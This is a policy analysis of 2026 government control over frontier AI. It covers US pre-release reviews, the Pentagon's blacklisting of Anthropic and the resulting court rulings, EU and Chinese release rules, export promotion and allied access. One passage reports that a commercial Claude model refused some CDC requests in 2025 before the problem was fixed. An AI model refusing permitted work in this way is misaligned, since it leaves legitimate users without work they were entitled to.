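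OpenAI also limited its release of GPT-5.6 in June, but it did so at the government's request and gave officials its partners' names. The release came 24 days after Trump signed the order and five weeks before the review framework was due. HSF Kramer noted in late June that the government had not published the framework's procedures or standards. Officials were therefore influencing a release before developers could read the rules for doing so. Their request to delay the public launch also went beyond the order, which provides only for early access and the choice of partners.

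### How voluntary is the review?

Developers can legally decline a review, but the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) points out that taking part can bring credibility and access to trusted customers. The firm also advises developers to check how the government will protect their trade secrets and how long it will keep access. One developer, Anthropic, wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases.

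But officials can put heavy pressure on a company that refuses. Ten days after signing the order, the government used export law to cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic had already given officials a preview, according to HSF Kramer, so taking part in a review doesn't guarantee a smooth release. Taking part may have helped Anthropic get the restriction lifted quickly, although nobody can know how a less cooperative company would have fared.

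The review is more like an informal licence than a voluntary service for the few developers whose models alarm officials. It is probably voluntary for everyone else, since the government has shown little interest in delaying weaker models. One advantage of an informal system is that officials can change what they test as models improve, much faster than Congress could. But if officials ask for more time, a developer has no deadline to hold them to and no formal decision to challenge in court.

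### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The agreement allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without a human decision. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude or block a forbidden use.

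That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" term in all its AI contracts.

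The government had a reasonable argument for setting the limits itself, because voters can remove a President who misuses the military but cannot remove a company's chief executive. A commander also needs to know that a tool will work. The commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, though Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier makes operations uncertain when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

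Anthropic's equally ordinary argument was that a company may decline to sell its product for a job it considers unsafe. The Pentagon could buy from another supplier, and Amodei offered to help it switch.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company.

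The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two laws. It was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Yet on 4 March Emil Michael, the official whose memorandum justified the designation, emailed Amodei about draft contract wording and said "we are very close here".

Losing the contract would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's claim that the designation cost it billions in lost business. A developer can fairly easily give up one customer to keep its principles, but few could afford to if other companies also had to stop doing business with them.

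#### The rulings of August and September

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress had assigned cases under one of the laws to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the May hearing the government's lawyer said the main issue was trust and warned that Anthropic might add new red lines.

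On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and the record showed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model it had delivered. Lin also noted that officials were talking to Anthropic about how to use Mythos, even though they had called the company a threat. She blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

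On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, even with good intentions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic couldn't change a model it had already delivered, but the majority did not find this decisive, because the Pentagon would need new versions and Anthropic would train them.

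| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a procurement law for sensitive military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a hostile motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Free speech | The government unlawfully punished criticism | Anthropic lost its place over a contract term, not its views |
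| Lack of advance notice | Violated Anthropic's right to due process | Lawful because of urgency; any breach of the statute was harmless |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The two readings of the statutes are compatible, and the Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. The findings on motive are much harder to reconcile. Hegseth tied his deadline to the contract term, which supports the appeals court's finding, but he and Trump also publicly attacked the company's politics and "arrogance", which supports Lin's. Officials may have had both motives. Anthropic's refusal explains why the Pentagon wanted a new supplier, while anger at the company better explains why officials tried to drive away its other customers.

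The appeals ruling could affect other developers, because all of them shape their models' behaviour through training. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. She thought the law applied only to deceptive or subversive acts, and that Congress had not meant it for a contractor that openly enforced limits on its product.

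The Pentagon had said on 3 September that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The government was likely to appeal against Lin's decision, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

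The dispute complicates the prediction that governments will restrict AI as it becomes more valuable. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude more freely and punished Anthropic for keeping its restrictions, but in June the Commerce Department imposed restrictions of its own on the company. In both cases, officials wanted the final say over who could use a powerful model and for what. They may gain more of that control through purchasing. HSF Kramer reported in June that the government had proposed contract terms giving it free use of any AI tool it buys.

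### Release rules in Europe and China

The European Union relies more on published law. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", and the European Commission can designate other models as well. Developers must test these models, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model in the EU.

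A developer that ignores such a demand faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. That is enough to make most companies comply if they want to stay in the European market, but a developer could instead launch only outside Europe.

The EU AI Act does not require the Commission's permission before release, so a dangerous model could be on sale for weeks before officials finish evaluating it. American officials may see a model earlier if the developer cooperates. The European process is slower, but it gives developers written duties and a right to challenge the Commission's decisions in court. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have settled a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon.

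China checks many AI services before launch. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration if it offers the public in mainland China a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The authorities had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. They can also block foreign services that break the rules.

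These checks mostly concern what Chinese users may read. A 2024 technical standard requires companies to prepare at least 500 questions that their service should refuse, and the service must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a second set that it should answer. The forbidden content includes calls to overthrow the state as well as violence and discrimination. A model could do well on these tests and still be very good at finding software flaws. The motive is mostly domestic political control, and it would exist even if AI had little economic or military value.

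| | US executive order | EU AI Act | China's 2023 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a model in | A classified test of cyber abilities | Training compute, or designation by the Commission | A public service that could influence opinion |
| When officials look | Before early partners get the model, if the developer agrees | Mostly after release | Before public launch |
| Can officials stop a release? | Not under the order itself | They can restrict or withdraw a model | Yes, by withholding registration |
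| Models used only inside the developer | Only if the developer volunteers them | Disputed | Not covered |

### Models that developers keep for themselves

Most release rules apply only once outsiders get access to a model, but a developer can get a good deal of value from a model without releasing it. The developer's engineers can use the model to write software, search for security flaws or help train the next one. A strong internal model could also do harm, for instance if a foreign spy stole its weights or an employee used it to attack someone.

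Under the June order, developers may ask the NSA about a model still under development. But the order schedules the government's 30 days of access based on the date a developer plans to share the model with partners, and a model for internal use has no such date. China's 2023 rules expressly exclude companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

The EU's position is less clear. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Its preamble says that a model used purely for internal processes need not count as being on the market if those processes are not essential to serving customers and do not affect people's rights. But the same passage says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, so a developer and the Commission could each cite it in a dispute.

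California goes further than the federal government. A state law in force since January 2026 requires large frontier developers to send officials summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But the state cannot forbid a company to use these models. The reporting requirement may not last, because a draft federal law would temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

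Stricter release rules could widen the gap between the models developers use privately and those they release. If releasing a model means a month's delay and the risk of a sudden export ban, a developer has more reason to use it privately first. Private use also prevents competitors from distilling the model. But a developer can't keep a model private indefinitely, because training is expensive and investors expect sales.

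Governments could close some of the gap by requiring a review when a developer begins to use a powerful model widely among its own staff. Officials would then see the model earlier, and the developer could not avoid review by postponing release. But researchers try out many unfinished versions, and officials could not test each one without slowing ordinary work. Reviewers would also need access to some of the company's most valuable secrets, which spies could then try to steal from the reviewers as well as the company. Applying the rule only to models above a published capability threshold would limit both problems, but it would depend on developers reporting honestly how well their unreleased models perform.

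## Export promotion, allies and countries that depend on foreign AI

Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so developers want as many customers as they can get, including foreign ones. Governments also have a reason to allow foreign sales, because exports can give them influence over other countries. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that a state gains this influence when its trading partners would suffer from an interruption in trade and could not easily find another supplier. A government can threaten to cut off only existing customers, so even officials who want that power need exports first.

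### What a closed border would cost

Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80 per cent of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States. In February 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in India alone. But use is a poor guide to revenue. OpenAI, for example, was giving many Indians a paid plan free for a year. Anthropic says a much narrower restriction, its own decision to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue.

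Losing foreign customers can turn a developer's profit into a loss, because its research and training costs don't fall when sales do. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer earns $20 billion a year at home and $20 billion abroad. It spends half its revenue on running its models and another $15 billion on research and training, which leaves a profit of $5 billion. If its government blocks foreign sales, the developer has only $10 billion left after running costs, and it loses $5 billion a year unless it cuts research. A government that blocked sales for long could therefore slow down the companies whose lead it wanted to protect.

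### The American export programme

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete AI systems, and the department launched a programme that October, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. Officials have since renamed it the American SI Exports Program, short for "Super Intelligence".

Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), an American company leads a group of suppliers that must offer everything a foreign buyer needs: chips and data centres, data preparation, models, security and applications. Officials presume that the hardware serves the national interest if at least 51 per cent of its value is American. That threshold could be hard to meet because most leading-edge chips come from Taiwan, but officials can still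 approve a package that falls short.

Chinese companies may not join, even as subcontractors, and no package may include a Chinese open-weight model. Other foreign companies can supply the main hardware or the models only in exceptional cases, and only for their own country. A French developer's closed model could therefore go into a package for France but not one for Germany.

In return, the government promotes approved packages abroad and may offer faster reviews of export licences and referrals for public finance. It does not guarantee any of this support, or that it will grant a licence.

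#### What the programme had achieved by late 2026

The program started slowly. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described delays and some confusion before applications opened in April. IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reported that the department had received 78 applications by the end of June, three times its own estimate, and that officials were warning that they had too few staff. Under the timetable in the call, even the last applicants could have expected a decision around 20 September, but the department did not announce its first choices until 16 November.

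It chose 33 groups led by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). Selection gives a group access to government support but not an export contract. The numbers so far therefore show how many American companies want help with selling, but are little evidence of foreign demand.

Even a signed contract would not prove that the programme worked, because the company might have made the sale without it. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the programme to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. CNAS (2025) had likewise recommended saving public money for strategically important exports that the market would not deliver alone. Salesforce, one of the chosen companies, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries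 (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*), so it would surely make some of its next foreign sales without official help.

Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for help with a single deal in which they supply only the parts the buyer wants. This should suit buyers better, because few governments need a whole new AI system at once. But officials can more easily take credit for a sale that was already nearly complete.

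Supporters of export promotion expect benefits beyond revenue. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* argues that American standards will spread as American AI becomes "the global default". That is more plausible for data centres than for models. A country that has built a data centre around Nvidia's chips will probably keep using them for years, but a programmer can often replace one hosted model with another in an afternoon.

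#### Chips for Qatar

A week after choosing the 33 groups, the department announced a more concrete deal, in which it committed to authorising up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Qatar's national AI company can have up to 100,000 of them, and American companies can put up to 200,000 in data centres they run there. The deal includes rules on physical security, remote access and checking customers' identities.

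By number of chips, that is about six times Qatar's basic allowance under the abandoned Diffusion Rule, which was measured in H100s. The department values the exports at "tens of billions of dollars". Even $20 billion would come to about $67,000 per chip, so the figure probably includes servers and other equipment. The figure is also the most that officials will permit, and Qatar may buy less.

American officials were promoting and restricting exports at almost the same time. The rule on rented chips, which also requires licences for sales to five countries, took effect four days before the Qatar announcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns in the rule that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter limits on chips. The two policies are fairly consistent if Washington aims to decide who gets American AI and on what terms. A country whose economy depends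 on American chips has more to fear from such a warning.

### China's cheap and open models

China cannot yet offer complete packages on the same scale, because Huawei has too few chips even for Chinese customers. Its companies compete mainly with models, which they sell cheaply online or release as free weights. Chinese models lead in usage on the marketplace OpenRouter, although its customers are not typical of all AI users.

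Poorer countries and public institutions have been receptive to Chinese models. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people elsewhere. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme released a version of its South-east Asian language model built on Alibaba's Qwen, after building earlier versions on Meta's Llama and other models. Singapore is rich and has close ties to America, but Qwen was free and handled Asian languages well.

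This popularity has brought in little money. MiniMax, one of the more international Chinese developers, had revenue of about $53 million in the first nine months of 2025. Roughly $38 million of that, just over 70 per cent, came from outside mainland China, which is a small fraction of what Anthropic said it gave up by refusing Chinese-linked customers.

Open weights also give Beijing less power over foreign users than hosted access gives Washington. Nobody can switch off a downloaded model, which is part of its appeal, though customers who use Chinese models online depend on the provider for access. China may still gain influence more gradually, as foreign engineers learn its tools and come to expect new versions.

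American chips and Chinese models often complement each other. The export programme keeps Qwen out of its approved packages, but a buyer with a data centre of Nvidia chips can still download Qwen and run it on them. The United States could then sell the hardware while a Chinese developer supplied the model that people used.

### How other governments reacted to the June cut-off

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in the French town of Évian three days after the June order. Euronews reflected the European mood in its headline, *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026). Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight", according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

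The British MP Al Carns complained that researchers, companies and hospitals had lost a model they were testing. Any such tests had lasted three days at most, unless the hospitals had early access. His complaint would be stronger after a year of use, when a hospital might have reorganized its work around the model.

European leaders mostly asked for access, despite talk of independence. B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said Europe and America use each other's technology and have connected financial systems, so both benefit if Europeans can safely use the best models. Because of these connections, a flaw in a European bank's software can affect an American bank within hours.

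The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has a particular interest in equal access because EU law requires it to run the platform through which manufacturers report flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Yet no European organisation was on the list of approved users when the US government partly restored access to Mythos 5. Europeans would still benefit when an American company used Mythos 5 to fix software they also used, but they had no say in which software was fixed first.

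Britain is better placed than most countries because its AI Security Institute tests leading American models, including Mythos 5. Developers value the results, so they have a reason to keep giving the institute access. But access for testing does not allow others in Britain, such as hospitals, to use the models.

India and South Korea are not in the G7, but their leaders attended its Évian summit as guests. An article in Just Security argues that India is hedging against relying too heavily on American technology because the United States has moved away from predictable export rules. Even so, in February 2026 India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that cooperates on the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips. South Korea faced a more immediate problem, because the United States was suspicious of one of its telecommunications firms.

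### Can other countries build their own?

Governments announce funding for national AI much faster than they spend it, and most of the models they have supported are small. The table gives examples, with dates because the totals keep changing.

| Place | Announced or approved | Models built there |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | €200 billion, of which €150 billion was private pledges (February 2025) | Mistral's models, mostly with private money |
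| Japan | About ¥1 trillion in state support over five years (reported December 2025) | Several smaller models, such as Preferred Networks' PLaMo |
| South Korea | More than 260,000 Nvidia chips, mostly for private companies (October 2025) | SK Telecom's A.X K1, with 519 billion parameters |
| India | ₹103.7 billion, about $1.25 billion (March 2024) | Sarvam's model with 105 billion parameters |
| Switzerland | Time on a public supercomputer | Apertus, with 70 billion parameters |
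| Qatar | Up to 300,000 American chips by 2028 (November 2026) | Fanar, a small Arabic model |

Governments can spend far less on AI than they planned. India, for example, budgeted ₹20 billion for its AI programme in the financial year 2025–26 but later cut the estimate to about ₹8 billion. Delays in buying chips may explain some of the cut.

A medium-sized country could afford a single large training run. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in China's draft export list, takes about 70 million hours of H100 time at 40 per cent of peak speed. At $2 an hour, that costs $140 million, less than many countries pay for two fighter jets. Switzerland's Apertus, trained on 15 trillion tokens, used about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual formula, about a sixteenth as many as a run at China's threshold.

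But the final training run is only a small part of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, mostly on experiments and other work besides the final training runs of its released models. Japan's ¥1 trillion (about $6.4 billion) comes to $1.3 billion a year, roughly a quarter of OpenAI's 2024 bill, and the frontier has become more expensive since. A country also has to keep paying, because a model that matches the frontier in January may be well behind it by the summer.

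A country willing to stay some months behind the frontier can spend much less by adapting open-weight models. But then it has to decide what counts as independent. In January 2026 South Korea dropped the internet company Naver from its national model project because Naver's model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. That decision makes sense if officials fear hidden flaws or want Korean engineers to learn every step of building a model. If they mainly fear losing access to foreign AI, a downloaded Chinese component is safer than an American service, because nobody can withdraw it.

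Several countries could share the cost of a frontier model. If ten governments each paid $1 billion a year, they would have twice what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. They would still have to agree on where to put the data centre, which companies would do the work and who could use the model first, the same questions that make them uneasy about depending on the US government.

### Does restriction defeat itself?

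Bracy reports that nearly 80 security executives and experts wrote to the US government in June to say that the order had created market uncertainty and put American leadership in AI at risk. If buyers switch to Chinese or home-grown systems in response, a restriction will shrink the American lead it was meant to protect.

Some of the evidence for this claim consists of plans that were under way before the order, so the order cannot have caused them. The European Commission had already proposed its package of measures for technological independence. Canada published a national AI strategy with similar aims in the same week as the order, but a government needs more than a few days to write one. Fear of American pressure was already driving both plans, though the order probably helped their supporters.

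For most customers, keeping a backup is also cheaper than leaving American providers. Suppose a foreign company spends $10 million a year on American AI and would lose $20 million if Washington cut it off. Switching to a local provider would cost 20 per cent more (in the middle of McKinsey's estimated range), or an extra $2 million a year. Keeping an open-weight model tested and ready as a backup would cost $300,000 a year and prevent 80 per cent of the loss. The table shows the expected yearly cost of each choice, beyond the company's normal spending. All the figures except McKinsey's price range are invented.

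| Yearly chance of a cut-off | Do nothing | Keep a backup | Move to a local provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.2 million | $0.34 million | $2 million |
| 10% | $2 million | $0.7 million | $2 million |
| 50% | $10 million | $2.3 million | $2 million |

The backup is the cheapest choice at any risk between about 2 and 42 per cent. Organisations with more to lose will leave at a lower risk. A hospital network that pays the same prices but stands to lose $200 million should prefer the local provider at a 10 per cent risk, as long as that provider does not itself depend on an American cloud company. Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer whom Bracy quotes, advises companies to plan for AI models becoming unavailable. For most companies, that would mean something like the backup.

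In this example the American developer keeps its revenue, but Washington loses most of its leverage, because the company with a backup would lose only $4 million in a cut-off, a fifth of what it would lose without one. Restrictions may therefore weaken American influence well before they reduce American sales. Many of the backups will be Chinese, since the most capable downloadable models are Chinese.

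The claim is weaker for chips. Qatar agreed to its deal five months after the June order, and few buyers can get advanced chips in such numbers elsewhere. A country's home-grown AI may depend on Nvidia's chips for many years, much like the "ITAR-free" satellites that turned out to contain controlled American parts.

### Trusted access for allies

Washington could reduce allies' incentive to leave by promising them access to US models that it denies to others. Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026) reported in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* that G7 leaders in Évian considered such a scheme for a limited number of partners. The scheme would help those partners build stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*.

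Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Canada supported the idea, but the summit produced nothing binding. Such an alliance would suit both companies because it would keep foreign markets open to them. It would appeal less to a European developer that hopes to replace them.

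The US already has a group of partners to build on in Pax Silica. On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, the US government announced plans to expand the group (Combs, 2026, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*). In August the State Department started a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (PYMNTS, 2026). Faster trade in materials and chips helps members, but it does not entitle them to use any particular model.

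A promise of access gives little assurance if officials can withdraw that access overnight, as they could with the June list of approved organisations. Allies would have more reason to rely on American models if Washington gave them written criteria and, say, 90 days' notice of any withdrawal except in an emergency. American officials would resist a broad promise, because the June order dealt with the kind of case they would call an emergency.

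Washington could offer allies more security by letting them keep a copy of the weights in their own data centres. But each copy gives spies another target. If every host had an independent 2 per cent chance of losing its copy each year, the chance of at least one leak in a given year would be about 13 per cent with seven hosts and 55 per cent with 40. Hosted access avoids that risk but leaves America able to cut allies off. A workable club might give many allies copies of somewhat older models and hosted access to the newest one, so that a cut-off would set members back by months rather than leave them with nothing.

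### The Manchester Compact

Britain is seeking an AI agreement that would include both America's allies and its rivals. In September its prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered Britain as an honest broker for a global deal, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact", which would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. The G20 leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027 (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026).

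The G20 includes the United States, China, the EU, India, Japan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, so its talks would include nearly every government with a large stake in the question. It works by consensus, and its declarations are not binding. The United States and China both signed a general statement on AI safety at Bletchley Park in 2023, but the United States and Britain refused to sign the one in Paris in February 2025. The Trump administration may not want to commit to a G20 declaration either.

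The proposal is mainly about keeping AI under human control and would not give any country a right to use another's models, but it could make sudden cut-offs less likely. If governments accepted the same independent tests, American officials would find it harder to withdraw a model that had passed, and foreign customers could see why a model had failed. Incident reports would be harder to share, because a report that explained how to get round a model's safeguards would help attackers in every country that received it. Governments would probably share only that a flaw existed and how serious it was.

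Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham's government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, although Parliament is pressing for stronger oversight. Waiting avoids passing British rules that a later agreement might contradict, but it means asking other countries to accept duties that Britain has not yet put into its own law. Models also spread quickly, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is already available to download, so an agreement reached in November 2027 would come too late to decide who may have cyber abilities like those of Mythos 5.
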